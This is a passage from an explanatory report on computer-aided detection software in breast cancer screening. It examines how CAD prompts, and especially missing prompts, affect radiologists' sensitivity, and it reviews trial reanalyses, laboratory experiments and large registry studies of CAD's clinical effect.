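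The trial data allow a rough estimate of how many of the 13 lost recalls luck could explain. Readers changed their decision between the two readings on 14% of the cancers and 18% of the normal cases. If all these changes were random, about a third of the variance in the ability scores would be due to luck. The six best readers had an average ability of about 0.70, judging by the published histogram, so regression to the mean would lead them to make about ten fewer recalls across all 60 cancers on a second reading. If half of those were on the difficult cancers, luck would explain about five of the 13 lost recalls.

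Luck could explain more of the fall in sensitivity. If the six readers' whole lead on difficult cancers was luck, their sensitivity should have fallen to their colleagues' 29%, a loss of about ten recalls. It fell to about 26%, and the further loss of three recalls out of 90 could easily be chance.

The City group had already answered this objection better in 2008, when Alberdi and colleagues studied the individual features that readers had marked. They averaged ability and difficulty over the readings with and without CAD, so that a lucky session without CAD could not by itself create an apparent loss. They still found a significant loss among the most able 10% to 20% of readers, on features that about half of all readings had missed, which makes it more likely that the loss was real. Less able readers, who made up more than two-thirds of the group, gained from prompts, mostly on features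 of moderate difficulty. But the readings came from the same trial, so the analysis cannot show that the pattern would appear again with other readers.

All the features in that part of the 2008 analysis carried correct prompts, yet the best readers apparently became less likely to report the cancers the software had marked. Missing prompts do not easily explain this result. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts may distract such readers, and that a reader who has seen many false prompts may take a marginal finding less seriously because it has a prompt.

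In their 2013 analysis, Povyakalo and colleagues separated the correctly prompted cancers from the others and found no significant change among the six readers in either group. Their fitted formulas give a larger maximum loss for correctly prompted cancers (−0.43) than for cancers that CAD missed (−0.16), though the first figure again rests on the single most able reader. The six readers also did significantly worse with CAD on interval cancers, by about 12 points, but CAD had correctly prompted nine of the 20 interval cancers in the trial. The analysis therefore links the loss to difficult cancers and not specifically to wrong or missing prompts.

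The paper's figures for CAD's own performance do not agree. One table lists 45 of the 60 cancers as correctly prompted, which matches the decision counts in the 2005 reanalysis. Another lists correct prompts on 37 of the easier cancers and four of the difficult ones, a total of 41. The 45 prompted cancers are not the same group as the easier cancers, which also happened to number 45. The discrepancy between 45 and 41 does not affect the comparison of the six readers with and without CAD, which does not use the prompt counts, but it slightly changes any calculation of how often CAD and the readers missed the same cancers.

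An experiment with spelling and grammar checkers makes it more plausible that computer aids can do more harm to skilled people. Galletta and colleagues found that when the software failed to flag an error, the performance of more skilled users suffered more than that of less skilled users. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues cite this experiment in a handbook chapter, *Computer Aided Detection*. They also argue that less sensitive readers rarely recognised the difficult cancers anyway, so any harm from CAD must have fallen on the more sensitive ones. The trial's data do not support this argument, because the 44 less discriminating readers correctly recalled difficult cancers 193 times without CAD, which left many correct decisions that CAD could have changed.

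A clinic could not use these findings to predict which readers CAD will hinder. The studies measure ability by scores on a test with known answers, not by seniority. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a study of 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with newer AI, found that experience did not reliably predict who would benefit.

### When the reader and CAD miss the same cancers

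CAD can help detect a cancer only if it marks one that the reader would have missed. Its value therefore depends more on whether it marks the cancers readers tend to overlook than on how many it marks in total. Similarly, when engineers run two different programs on a safety-critical calculation and compare the outputs, the second program offers little protection if it fails on the same inputs as the first.

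Strigini and colleagues applied this reasoning to mammography. They assumed that the reader and the software examine each cancer separately, but that some cancers are harder than others for both. The chance that both miss a cancer is then

P(both miss) = P(reader misses) × P(CAD misses) + covariance.

The covariance measures how much the reader's and the software's chances of a miss rise and fall together from one cancer to the next. If it is zero, the errors are independent, and multiplying the two miss rates gives the probability that both miss a cancer. If it is positive, the reader and the software tend to miss the same cancers, and CAD protects less than its own miss rate would suggest. A negative covariance would be ideal, because CAD would tend to do better on the cancers that readers are more likely to miss.

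Povyakalo and colleagues give enough figures for easier and difficult cancers to work through an example. The example uses their lower count of 41 correctly prompted cancers, because that is the only count they break down by difficulty.

| | Easier cancers (45) | Difficult cancers (15) | All cancers (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers miss, without CAD | 9.9% | 69.4% | 24.7% |
| CAD misses | 17.8% | 73.3% | 31.7% |
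| Both miss | 1.8% | 50.9% | 14.0% |

Multiplying the two overall miss rates, 24.7% and 31.7%, suggests that the reader and CAD would both miss about 8% of cancers. This treats all the cancers as equally hard. Multiplying the rates separately for each group gives 1.8% for the easier cancers and 50.9% for the difficult ones. Three-quarters of the cancers are in the first group and a quarter in the second, so the overall rate is

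0.75 × 1.8% + 0.25 × 50.9% = 14.0%.

The covariance is the difference between 14% and 8%, about six percentage points. Nearly all the double misses come from the 15 difficult cancers.

According to the 2005 reanalysis by Alberdi and colleagues, the trial's readers, working without CAD, missed a cancer in 741 of 2,994 readings. CAD had correctly prompted the cancer in 314 of those 741 readings (42%) and had missed it too in the other 427 (14.3% of all readings). The paper also reports that CAD prompted 75% of all the cancers. A buyer who relied on that figure would have greatly overestimated how many of a reader's misses CAD would catch.

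CAD's measured performance depends heavily on the type of cancer in the test set. In the trial, CAD correctly prompted 36 of the 40 cancers that routine screening had found, but only 9 of the 20 interval cancers. A human reader had already found every cancer in the first group, so testing CAD on such cancers shows how well it agrees with readers at their best but gives little indication of how often it will help them.

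A tool that marks fewer cancers could therefore be more useful. Suppose that a different program missed 20 of the 45 easier cancers but only five of the 15 difficult ones. It would miss 42% of all cancers, compared with 32% for the real tool in this example. Yet only about 9% of cancers would be missed by both the reader and the program, compared with 14% with the real tool. Alberdi and colleagues suggest tuning CAD towards the kinds of cancer that readers overlook, and perhaps adjusting it for each reader. A designer would first have to know which kinds those are, and the trial could show which cancers were difficult only because 50 people had read the same films.

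Shared errors limit what CAD can achieve, but they do not explain why readers in the trial gained only half a percentage point of sensitivity when perfect use of the correct prompts would have given them about ten.

Human readers also tend to miss the same cancers as one another. The published histogram of difficulty allows a rough version of the same calculation for two people reading separately. If a cancer has a difficulty of 0.6, two randomly chosen readers will both miss it about 36% of the time. Averaged over the 60 cancers, they would both miss about 14%, about the same as one reader and CAD.

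By this measure, CAD could have caught as many missed cancers as a second reader. But it placed at least one prompt on about 82% of the normal cases, while the average reader in the trial wrongly recalled 18% of them. A second reader's decision to recall is therefore much stronger evidence of cancer than a CAD prompt.

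## Why a missing prompt changes a reader's decision

Because CAD marks most normal cases, a case with no prompt at all stands out, and readers seem to take notice of it. Researchers have suggested three reasons why a reader may then miss a cancer that they would have found alone:

- Incomplete search: the reader expects the software to mark anything important, stops looking early and never sees the cancer.
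- Reassurance: the reader sees a sign of cancer, is unsure about it, and dismisses it because it has no prompt.
- Rational weighing: the reader has learned how rarely unprompted cases contain cancer, and discounts the sign by roughly the right amount.

These explanations call for different remedies. Delaying the prompts could help a reader who would otherwise search too little, but it would not stop a reader from dismissing a suspicious sign when no prompt appears. Alberdi and colleagues point out in their handbook chapter that if readers already give missing prompts the right weight, training them to ignore missing prompts would make their decisions slightly worse.

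### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Eye tracking can show whether a reader looked at the cancer, and recording each reader's findings before the prompts appear can show which ones the reader later drops. Neither method separates reassurance from rational weighing, because either response can lead a reader to see the sign and then discount it. The two responses differ in how much the reader discounts the sign. A rational reader would rely heavily on missing prompts from software that rarely misses a cancer, and very little on missing prompts from poor software. A reader who simply feels reassured may react the same way to both.

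Signal detection theory provides a rougher way to test whether readers stop searching early or discount unprompted signs. Stopping early should lower discriminability (*d′*), because readers cannot suspect a cancer they never look at, while discounting unprompted signs should mainly raise the threshold for recall (*c*). In the City group's 2004 experiments, readers with CAD had both a lower *d′* and a higher *c* for unprompted cases. This fits a mixture of the two causes, but the result is inconclusive because the experiments compared different groups of readers and included only nine unprompted cancers.

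### Incomplete search

The idea that automation makes people less vigilant comes largely from aviation research. In experiments that Alberdi and colleagues review, Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their other instruments were completely reliable, yet many followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Mammogram readers, by contrast, have no fully reliable instrument to consult, only X-rays, which are often ambiguous.

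Readers also overlook parts of the image when they work without an aid. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists missed more than a third of the cancers they failed to report because their gaze never settled on the surrounding area. In the other misses, they presumably looked at the area but did not recognise the cancer or decided against reporting it.

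*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment on whether radiologists search differently when a newer AI aid is wrong. Adnan Taib and colleagues tested radiologists on 60 mammograms, with and without the aid. On the 14 cases in which the aid missed the cancer, sensitivity was 39% with it and 71% without. Radiologists using the aid also made fewer fixations (brief pauses of the gaze on one spot), at 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues concluded that the radiologists had searched less when the aid failed to highlight the right area.

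The difference in fixations is about 6%, which seems small compared with the drop of 32 percentage points in sensitivity. An average rate also does not show whether the radiologist looked at the cancer.

A radiologist cannot tell whether an unmarked image is normal or contains a cancer that the aid has missed, so if missing prompts reduce search, they should do so on both kinds of image. Taib and colleagues found no change in eye movements when the aid was right, which raises another difficulty. But they had few normal cases that the aid had correctly left unmarked, so they could easily have missed a change.

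### Reassurance about ambiguous signs

Some readers use prompts to judge signs they have already seen. Alberdi and colleagues describe fieldwork in which Hartswood and colleagues listened to readers at work. One reader, looking at a marked area in dense breast tissue, said they would probably have let it go without the prompt but would now probably recall the woman. Other readers treated the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall, although the product's label warned against this.

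The trial's paper forms also suggest that prompts affected readers' judgement as well as their attention. According to the handbook chapter, readers who had considered a lesion in both readings often rated it as more suspicious when they could see that CAD had marked it. A missing prompt could therefore plausibly make a visible sign look less suspicious.

Readers in the trial chose among four answers: recall, probably recall, probably no recall, and no recall. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) examined normal cases on which readers had been unsure without CAD. With CAD, the same readers tended to move closer to a firm "no recall". The researchers saw no similar shift for cancers and suggested that missing prompts had reassured the readers.

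Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found a related effect in people with no medical training. They taught 40 volunteers from the University of Warwick to find masses in mammograms and to classify them as cancerous or benign. When a red box marked the wrong place, volunteers who had found a cancer elsewhere in the image were more likely to call that cancer benign. The volunteers had already found the mass, so incomplete search cannot explain this error. Kunar and Watson note that the effect has appeared in some of their laboratory's experiments but not in others.

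### How much a missing prompt should count

Whether a missing prompt should reassure a reader depends on how often cancers and normal cases have no prompt. According to the 2004 paper, each of the British trial's three sets of 60 cases had one or two unprompted cancers and between six and eleven unprompted normal cases. At the midpoints of these ranges, 1.5 of 20 cancers (7.5%) and 8.5 of 40 normal cases (21%) had no prompt.

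Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a missing prompt, about 0.35. Cancers were roughly a third as likely as normal cases to have no prompt. (With the 18% of normal cases that the group's later reanalysis implies, the ratio would be about 0.4.) Bayes' theorem then gives the effect on the chance of cancer:

odds of cancer after seeing no prompt = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

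One in three cases in the trial was a cancer, so the odds of cancer beforehand were 1 to 2, or 0.5. Multiplying by 0.35 gives odds of about 0.18, or a 15% chance of cancer. The table shows the same calculation for the set the City group assembled in 2004, and for both sets at the prevalence of ordinary screening.

| | Trial sets | 2004 set |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with no prompt | 7.5% | 30% |
| Normal cases with no prompt | 21% | 60% |
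| Likelihood ratio of a missing prompt | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Chance of cancer, all cases in the set | 33% | 50% |
| Chance of cancer if there is no prompt | 15% | 33% |
| Chance of cancer if there is no prompt, at 0.5% prevalence | 0.18% | 0.25% |

A 15% chance of cancer does not justify dismissing a case. Among the women whom American readers recall with CAD, only about one in twenty has cancer, which is a third of that chance. Dutch readers are much stricter about whom they recall. Figures in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) show that nearly a third of the women recalled in the Netherlands in 2024 had cancer. But that average includes women with obvious tumours, so Dutch readers must also recall some women whose chance of cancer is much lower.

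A reader who relied on experience from the trial would also have put the chance at 15% in the 2004 set, less than half the true figure of 33%. Eight of the ten readers who returned the questionnaire thought the proportion of cancers in the new set was the same as in the trial or lower.

The same approach gives a rough estimate of how much stricter a rational reader should have become. If a missing prompt makes cancer 0.35 times as likely, the reader needs stronger evidence from the image to make up for it. In the model with two bell curves, and with the *d′* of 1.07 for unprompted cases read without CAD, the threshold should rise by

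−ln(0.35) / *d′* = 1.05 / 1.07 ≈ 0.98 standard deviations.

The observed difference in the threshold for unprompted cases was 0.54. By this estimate, the readers gave missing prompts only about half the weight their experience in the trial would have justified. The group with CAD was also less willing to recall correctly prompted cancers, which cannot be explained by readers weighing missing prompts rationally.

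The estimate assumes that a missing prompt is equally informative whatever the reader sees in the image. This is unlikely, because CAD and human readers tend to miss the same cancers. Povyakalo and colleagues report that CAD failed to mark 73% of the difficult cancers in the trial. Suppose a reader finds an ambiguous sign of this kind with no prompt on it. Even if the software never marked similar-looking harmless signs, the likelihood ratio would be 0.73. A suspicion of 10% should then fall only to about 7.5%, whereas the overall ratio of 0.35 would cut it to 3.7%. A reader who has learned how reliable the tool is on average will therefore tend to trust it too much on the hardest cases.

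### Missing prompts in ordinary screening

If the trial's likelihood ratio holds in ordinary screening, a missing prompt lowers the chance of cancer from about one in 200 to about one in 570. Of 10,000 screens, roughly 2,100 normal cases and four cancers would have no prompt. Readers pass nearly all these women anyway, so a missing prompt matters only when a reader has found something doubtful.

Suppose a reader recalls every woman whose chance of cancer seems to be at least 2%. If the reader applied the ratio of 0.35 to unprompted cases, they would no longer recall women whose chance had first seemed to be between 2% and about 5.5%. If the ratio were right, at least 49 healthy women would avoid a recall for each cancer missed. This exchange would be good by the reader's own standard, though a screening programme that bought CAD to find more cancers might disagree. Alberdi and colleagues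 cite research on warning systems which suggests that failing to act when no warning appears can be cost-effective and is not necessarily an error.

Practising radiologists do not seem to calculate these odds consciously. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* describes a test in which 28 radiologists estimated the chance that a mammogram showed cancer without seeing the image. They were given only the prevalence of cancer, the error rates of an imaginary CAD system and its result for that mammogram. They overestimated the chance of cancer by an average of 30 percentage points. In some trials, the system caught every cancer and its result was negative, so the correct answer was zero, but the radiologists still gave higher figures.

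A negative result reassured these radiologists less than it should have. But people who misjudge percentages on a screen may still learn from thousands of cases how often unprompted mammograms are normal, so radiologists could still be weighing missing prompts rationally. The test suggests, however, that printing the software's error rates in a manual would not be enough to teach readers how much a missing prompt should count.

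### Frequent false prompts and rare cancers

In the trial, 92.5% of cancers and 79% of normal cases had at least one prompt. A prompt therefore raised the chance of cancer only from 33% to 37%, while the absence of any prompt lowered it to 15%. Readers who paid more attention to missing prompts were responding to the more useful signal, although the designers had intended the prompts themselves to be useful.

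Reducing false prompts would not stop readers from being tempted to rely on the absence of prompts. If the software had marked only 40% of normal cases while marking as many cancers as before, the absence of prompts would have lowered the chance of cancer from 33% to about 6%. A more accurate tool gives readers more reason to feel reassured, which leaves them less prepared for the cancers it still misses. Experience may not correct this. Alberdi and colleagues argue that readers also learn from experience that the tool is usually right, and that the failures they learn to recognise mostly involve cancers they can find without help.

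False prompts can also cause misses without falsely reassuring the reader. Checking each one takes time, which may leave the reader less time for unmarked areas. Readers who have just dismissed several obviously false prompts may also dismiss a correct one beside them.

The rarity of cancer has a separate effect on search. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of images. They missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively. Wolfe and Van Wert later proposed that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they report a target. *The message matters* cites Evans and colleagues, who identified low prevalence as a cause of misses by expert mammogram readers in a clinic also.

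A reader in a screening clinic may therefore stop early with or without an aid. Kunar also describes an experiment by Drew and colleagues in which people searched for a letter T among Ls, and wrong prompts did more harm when targets were rare. If the same is true of mammograms, laboratory tests that include many cancers will underestimate the harm.

### Warnings from human technologists

In the Dutch screening programme, the technologists who take the X-rays also look through them for signs of cancer. When they see one, they can send the radiologist an audible and visual warning. Geertse, Setz-Pels and colleagues, in *Added Value of Prereading Screening Mammograms for Breast Cancer*, tested what these warnings do. From September 2017 to May 2019, radiologists saw the warnings in one month and not in the next, in a study that Health Imaging puts at 109,596 women. The work involved 41 technologists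 and 14 radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging's *Prereading of screening mammograms by technologists may not improve interpretation* gives the results:

| | Warnings shown | Warnings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 26.2% | 30.6% |
| Cancers found per thousand women | 6.4 | 6.5 |

The first two differences are statistically significant, and the third is not. When the radiologists could see the warnings, they recalled about three more women per thousand but did not find more cancers. Geertse told Diagnostic Imaging that technologists are sometimes too sensitive and give many warnings, which is also the usual complaint about CAD. Warnings from a colleague, like those from a machine, can therefore lead experienced readers to make false recalls.

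The study is much less informative about missing warnings. Radiologists could have missed more of the cancers without a warning and found more of those with one, leaving the total about the same, as seems to have happened in the British trial. If the women were split about evenly, radiologists found about 350 cancers in each half of the study, and a loss of 20 would have been well within the range of chance.

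Readers may trust a machine prompt and a human warning differently even when both are equally accurate, although the two would have the same effect if readers weighed them rationally. According to Alberdi and colleagues, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people tend to trust an automated aid whatever its reliability, and that this trust falls sharply once they notice its mistakes. Researchers would have to give readers the same marks, and tell some that they came from a colleague and others that they came from a computer, to find out whether a machine's missing prompts are more reassuring than a person's.

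### Delaying or hiding the prompts

The FDA's procedure relies on readers to examine the images before they call up the prompts. In the British trial and the first City experiment, professional readers received a similar instruction, but their printouts already showed the prompts. Any harm from missing prompts in those studies happened despite the instruction.

Kunar tested whether having the computer enforce the order helps. The participants were volunteers from the University of Warwick with no training in reading mammograms. In each condition of the first experiment, they judged 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. Of those 100 images, 60 had a prompt on the cancer, 20 had a prompt in the wrong place and 20 had no prompt. Another 225 prompts appeared on images without cancer.

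In one experiment, Kunar compared showing prompts with the image to letting volunteers request them. The volunteers requested prompts on only 34% of trials, so they could have missed seeing the software's marks on many cancers. In a second experiment, the prompts appeared either with the image or automatically after an initial search. When volunteers had to search first, they missed fewer cancers overall and made no more false alarms.

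Searching before seeing the prompts may still be worse than searching with no aid. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which viewers who knew that CAD would follow covered less of the image in their initial search than viewers who had no CAD. The two findings are compatible because Kunar compared searching first with seeing the prompts immediately, not with having no CAD.

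Alberdi and colleagues suggest that expecting prompts can also affect judgement. A reader who is unsure about a sign may provisionally decide against recall, knowing that the software will provide a second opinion. If no prompt appears, the decision stands. This reader follows the rules and never cancels a recall, but can still miss a cancer that they might have reported without CAD. Requiring readers to mark every doubtful feature before the prompts appear would at least record such cases, although the chapter warns that busy readers may find this cumbersome.

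A more radical approach is to show prompts only where the reader asks for them. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation on which readers clicked on a suspicious area. If the software had marked that area, an outline of it appeared, with a colour showing the software's estimate of how likely it was to be cancer. Readers could not display all the marks at once. The aim was to help them interpret what they had found, because many cancers are missed when a reader sees the signs but misjudges them.

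Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with some skill in reading mammograms each read 120 cases with and without the system. Forty of the cases contained cancers that the original screening had missed. Average sensitivity at false-positive rates below 10% rose from 25.1% to 34.8% with the system, a statistically significant gain, with almost no change in reading time. Most of the gain came from the non-radiologists, who improved from 25.2% to 39.2%. The radiologists improved from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four did worse.

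The workstation prevents a reader from skipping an area just because the whole image shows no marks there. But it may make a missing prompt more reassuring, because a reader who clicks on a doubtful sign and gets no response has what looks like a direct negative answer. Only seven of the 40 cancers had no mark at the software's chosen setting, which is too few to measure this risk well.

The same researchers also tested a formula that averaged the reader's suspicion of each finding with the software's score, counting the software's score as zero where there was no mark. For the radiologists, this gave an average sensitivity of 32.7%, compared with 29.3% when they consulted the marks themselves. Four radiologists are too few to establish that the formula is better, but the result suggests that missing marks contain useful information if they are given a consistent and limited weight.

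The workstation experiment compared readers who had the system only with readers who had no prompts. Kunar reports, however, that Hupse and colleagues compared prompts shown on request with prompts that appeared automatically, and found that readers detected masses better when they requested the prompts. Kunar objects that the test set in that study contained many cancers and that readers saw some images more than once.

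### Warning readers that the software can fail

Kunar and Watson tested warnings in three experiments, each with 40 university volunteers who had no training in reading mammograms. In each experiment, half the volunteers read a message about the benefits of CAD, and the other half read one about its drawbacks.

In the first experiment, the warning said that using CAD incorrectly could cause people to miss a cancer. The warning had no measurable effect on misses or false alarms.

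The second experiment used a much stronger message. It told one group of volunteers that the prompts were often incorrect and that they should ignore them, while the other group was told to use them. Half of the images contained a cancer. The volunteers who read the warning made fewer false alarms when a prompt was wrong. They also missed fewer cancers when the prompt was in the wrong place, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.04). The warning made no significant difference to how often volunteers found cancers that had no prompt.

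The third experiment used the strong message again, but only 10% of the images contained a cancer. The warning still reduced false alarms, but it no longer significantly reduced misses of any kind.

The strong warning therefore helped mainly against commission errors, and did not help with unprompted cancers in either experiment. No group received a neutral message, so the differences could come partly from the praise of CAD in the other group. The volunteers in the second experiment also took less than two seconds per image on average, which is hardly comparable to a radiologist's examination of four mammograms.

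As a more forceful reminder, Alberdi and colleagues propose planting a few fictitious cases with incorrect CAD output in readers' normal work, much as flight simulators expose pilots to unusually frequent mechanical failures. They expect this to work better than examples in training but to be more controversial.

Readers would not learn from warnings or planted cases that a particular tool has recently become worse. In an editorial on the 2026 eye-tracking experiment, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna wrote that even experienced radiologists may overlook a change in performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. Such tests could reveal a fall in sensitivity like the one the City group concealed from its readers.

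## What large screening studies found about the older software

CAD looked very promising in tests on selected cases, where cancers were common and readers knew they were taking part in a study. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have cut those misses by 77%. A radiologist who acted on every correct prompt would have found about 95% of the cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 17 of the 19 radiologists tested found more cancers with the software, but all 19 also recalled more women.

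Unlike in such tests, cancer is rare in clinics, the reader has a long list of mammograms to finish, and nobody knows at the time who has cancer. To measure CAD's effect in clinics, researchers linked screening records to cancer registries and compared mammograms read with and without the software.

### Clinics before and after they bought CAD

Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of this kind, published in 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during those years, and all seven bought the ImageChecker. The table shows their results.

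| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per thousand screens | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per thousand screens | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Specificity fell by three percentage points and biopsies rose by 19.7%, both statistically significant changes. The changes in sensitivity and in cancers found were not significant. These averages give a *d′* of 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 with it, while the threshold *c* falls from 0.22 to 0.07. Readers at the seven facilities apparently became more willing to recall women but no better at telling cancer from normal tissue. The City group's readers had become less willing to recall women.

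Fenton's team also compared all 43 facilities, adjusting for differences between patients, radiologists and clinics. The area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, a significant difference. This result is less secure than the before-and-after comparison because it partly compares the seven facilities that adopted CAD with 36 that never used it, and adjustment can account only for measured differences between them. Women at the 36 facilities were older and had denser breasts, and the radiologists there had more experience.

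The before-and-after comparison has weaknesses too. Clinics were not randomly assigned to use CAD, and something else may have changed at the same time. The seven clinics had recalled fewer women than the others before they bought the software (10.1% against 11.2%), so their recall rate might have risen anyway. But it rose well above the others' rate, and it stayed high when the researchers excluded each clinic's first three months of CAD use.

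The study's most serious limitation is that it included only 156 women with cancer whose screens were read with CAD. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity with CAD runs from 77.3% to 89.4%, which is consistent with either a substantial gain or a small loss. Fenton's team estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, to measure the effect on sensitivity reliably. The study is therefore good evidence that recalls and biopsies rose at these clinics, but only weak evidence about whether CAD affected the number of missed cancers.

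The cancers found also seemed to shift toward ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), whose share rose from 28.1% to 37.4%. DCIS consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and it often shows up as specks of calcium, which CAD marks readily. Finding it may prevent an invasive cancer later, but many of these growths develop slowly, and a woman may be treated for one that would never have harmed her. Finding more DCIS is therefore a less certain benefit than finding more invasive cancers. The detection rate for invasive cancers fell slightly, from 2.98 to 2.63 per thousand, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

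### Smaller changes in a larger study

Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) repeated the analysis on more than 1.6 million film mammograms from seven states. *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* reports that 25 of 90 facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months during the study. The number of women with cancer whose screens were read with CAD rose to 1,013, according to NEJM Clinician.

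The harm to healthy women was much smaller in the second study. At the clinics that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, and the share of women recalled rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The earlier study had found an increase in recalls six times as large. Readers may have learned to dismiss more false prompts, or newer versions of the software may have produced fewer. The two studies drew on the same national group of registries and overlapped in time, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

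After adjustment, the odds that a reader would recall a woman with cancer were 6% higher with CAD, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% lower to 33% higher. For readers who find 80% of cancers on their own, that interval means a sensitivity between 77% and 84% with CAD. For invasive cancer alone, the estimated odds were slightly lower with CAD. The invasive cancers that CAD users found were no smaller, no earlier in stage and no less likely to have reached the lymph nodes. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* reports that the researchers worried that CAD as clinics used it might have little or no effect on deaths from breast cancer.

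A third study from Fenton's group was somewhat more favorable to CAD. Fenton, Xing and colleagues (2013), in *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection*, examined the records of women insured by Medicare. They found more DCIS and more follow-up testing of healthy women where clinics used CAD, but also invasive cancers at earlier stages. That last finding conflicts with the 2011 result and is the best sign in the American records that CAD might have helped patients.

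### Digital mammograms

Digital images were already replacing film when those studies appeared, and defenders of CAD could argue that both the software and its users had improved. Lehman and colleagues tested this argument on the 625,625 digital screening mammograms described at the start of the report. Radiologists had read 495,818 of them with CAD and 129,807 without.

| | Without CAD | With CAD |
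|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per thousand screens | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per thousand screens | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| DCIS found per thousand screens | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Interval cancers per thousand screens | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Only the difference in DCIS is statistically significant. The results did not change when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit. By 2009 the increase in recalls had disappeared and CAD no longer seemed to do healthy women much harm, but it still did not help readers find more cancers.

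The 95% confidence interval for the number of cancers found runs from 16% fewer with CAD to 15% more. This rules out the 20% gain that enthusiasts had claimed, but the study could have missed a gain of 5% or 10%.

The two groups of women also differed in ways that could affect the comparison. About 83% of the screens with CAD were of non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49% of those without. Clinics had not recorded breast density for 40% of the screens without CAD and 14% of those with it. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for age, race, time since the last mammogram, year and registry. They acknowledge that radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms, which would make the software look worse than it was.

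### Radiologists who read both ways

Differences in skill between radiologists could also distort the comparison, so Lehman and colleagues looked separately at 107 radiologists who had read some screening mammograms with CAD and some without, often because they worked at more than one clinic. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without, and their specificity was 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without. The statistically significant fall in sensitivity is the strongest evidence from routine practice that CAD can make readers miss cancers.

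This result rests on few cancers. Half of these radiologists used CAD for more than 93% of their screens, and together they read only 45,990 screens without it. At the usual rate of about five cancers per thousand, those screens would have included about 225 women with cancer, so the gap of 6.3 points amounts to about 14 women. The confidence interval for the odds of recalling a woman with cancer runs from 3% to 71% lower with CAD, so the result barely reached significance. Comparing a radiologist with herself also does not account for any differences between the patients at her two workplaces.

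Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was one of several subgroup analyses. They connect the result with Taplin's experiment, in which radiologists using CAD recalled fewer of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. The connection is plausible, but their analysis did not include where the software had placed its prompts, so it cannot show whether the additional misses were omission errors.

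Taplin's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. In the British trial, CAD left a quarter of cancers unmarked, and in Taplin's experiment, readers found seven percentage points fewer of the cancers that CAD left unmarked. If both figures hold and prompts add nothing on the other cancers, overall sensitivity falls by slightly less than two points. The difference in Lehman's full data was two points, which is compatible with the laboratory evidence, though even half a million screens read with CAD were too few to confirm an effect of that size. The six-point difference among the 107 radiologists is larger than the experiments would lead us to expect.

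### An objection to measuring sensitivity this way

In a clinic without CAD, a cancer that the reader misses counts as a miss only if a doctor diagnoses it before the next screening or within a year. Otherwise, the registry records the first screen as a correct "normal". Levman (2013) argues in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that this overstates the sensitivity of unaided readers and hides much of CAD's benefit.

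His example is a clinic that finds 800 cancers a year, while another 200 patients learn they have cancer after a normal screen. Its measured sensitivity is 800/1,000, or 80%. The clinic then buys CAD and finds 100 additional cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden until the next round. Its measured sensitivity becomes 900/1,100, or 81.8%. The clinic finds 12.5% more cancers, but its measured sensitivity rises by less than two points. If the registry had included the 100 hidden cancers in the first year, the unaided figure would have been 800/1,100, or 72.7%, and the improvement would have been nine points.

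The arithmetic is right, and it applies to both of Fenton's before-and-after studies and to Lehman's later one. A small change in sensitivity in such data is therefore weak evidence that CAD did nothing. But hidden cancers can only shrink a real gain, not turn it into a loss, so they cannot explain why the 2011 study found *lower* sensitivity with CAD than in clinics that never used it, although Levman suggests they could. By his own formula, if CAD adds *x* cancers, measured sensitivity becomes (800 + *x*)/(1,000 + *x*), which is always above 80%.

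Levman recommends counting the cancers that a clinic finds in its first round with CAD, because this does not require knowing about the cancers it missed. The clinics in Fenton's 2007 study had used CAD for an average of 18 months, which is close to a first round for women who come every year or two. They found 1% more cancers per thousand screens than before they adopted CAD, but the study had too few cancers to rule out the 12.5% increase in Levman's example.

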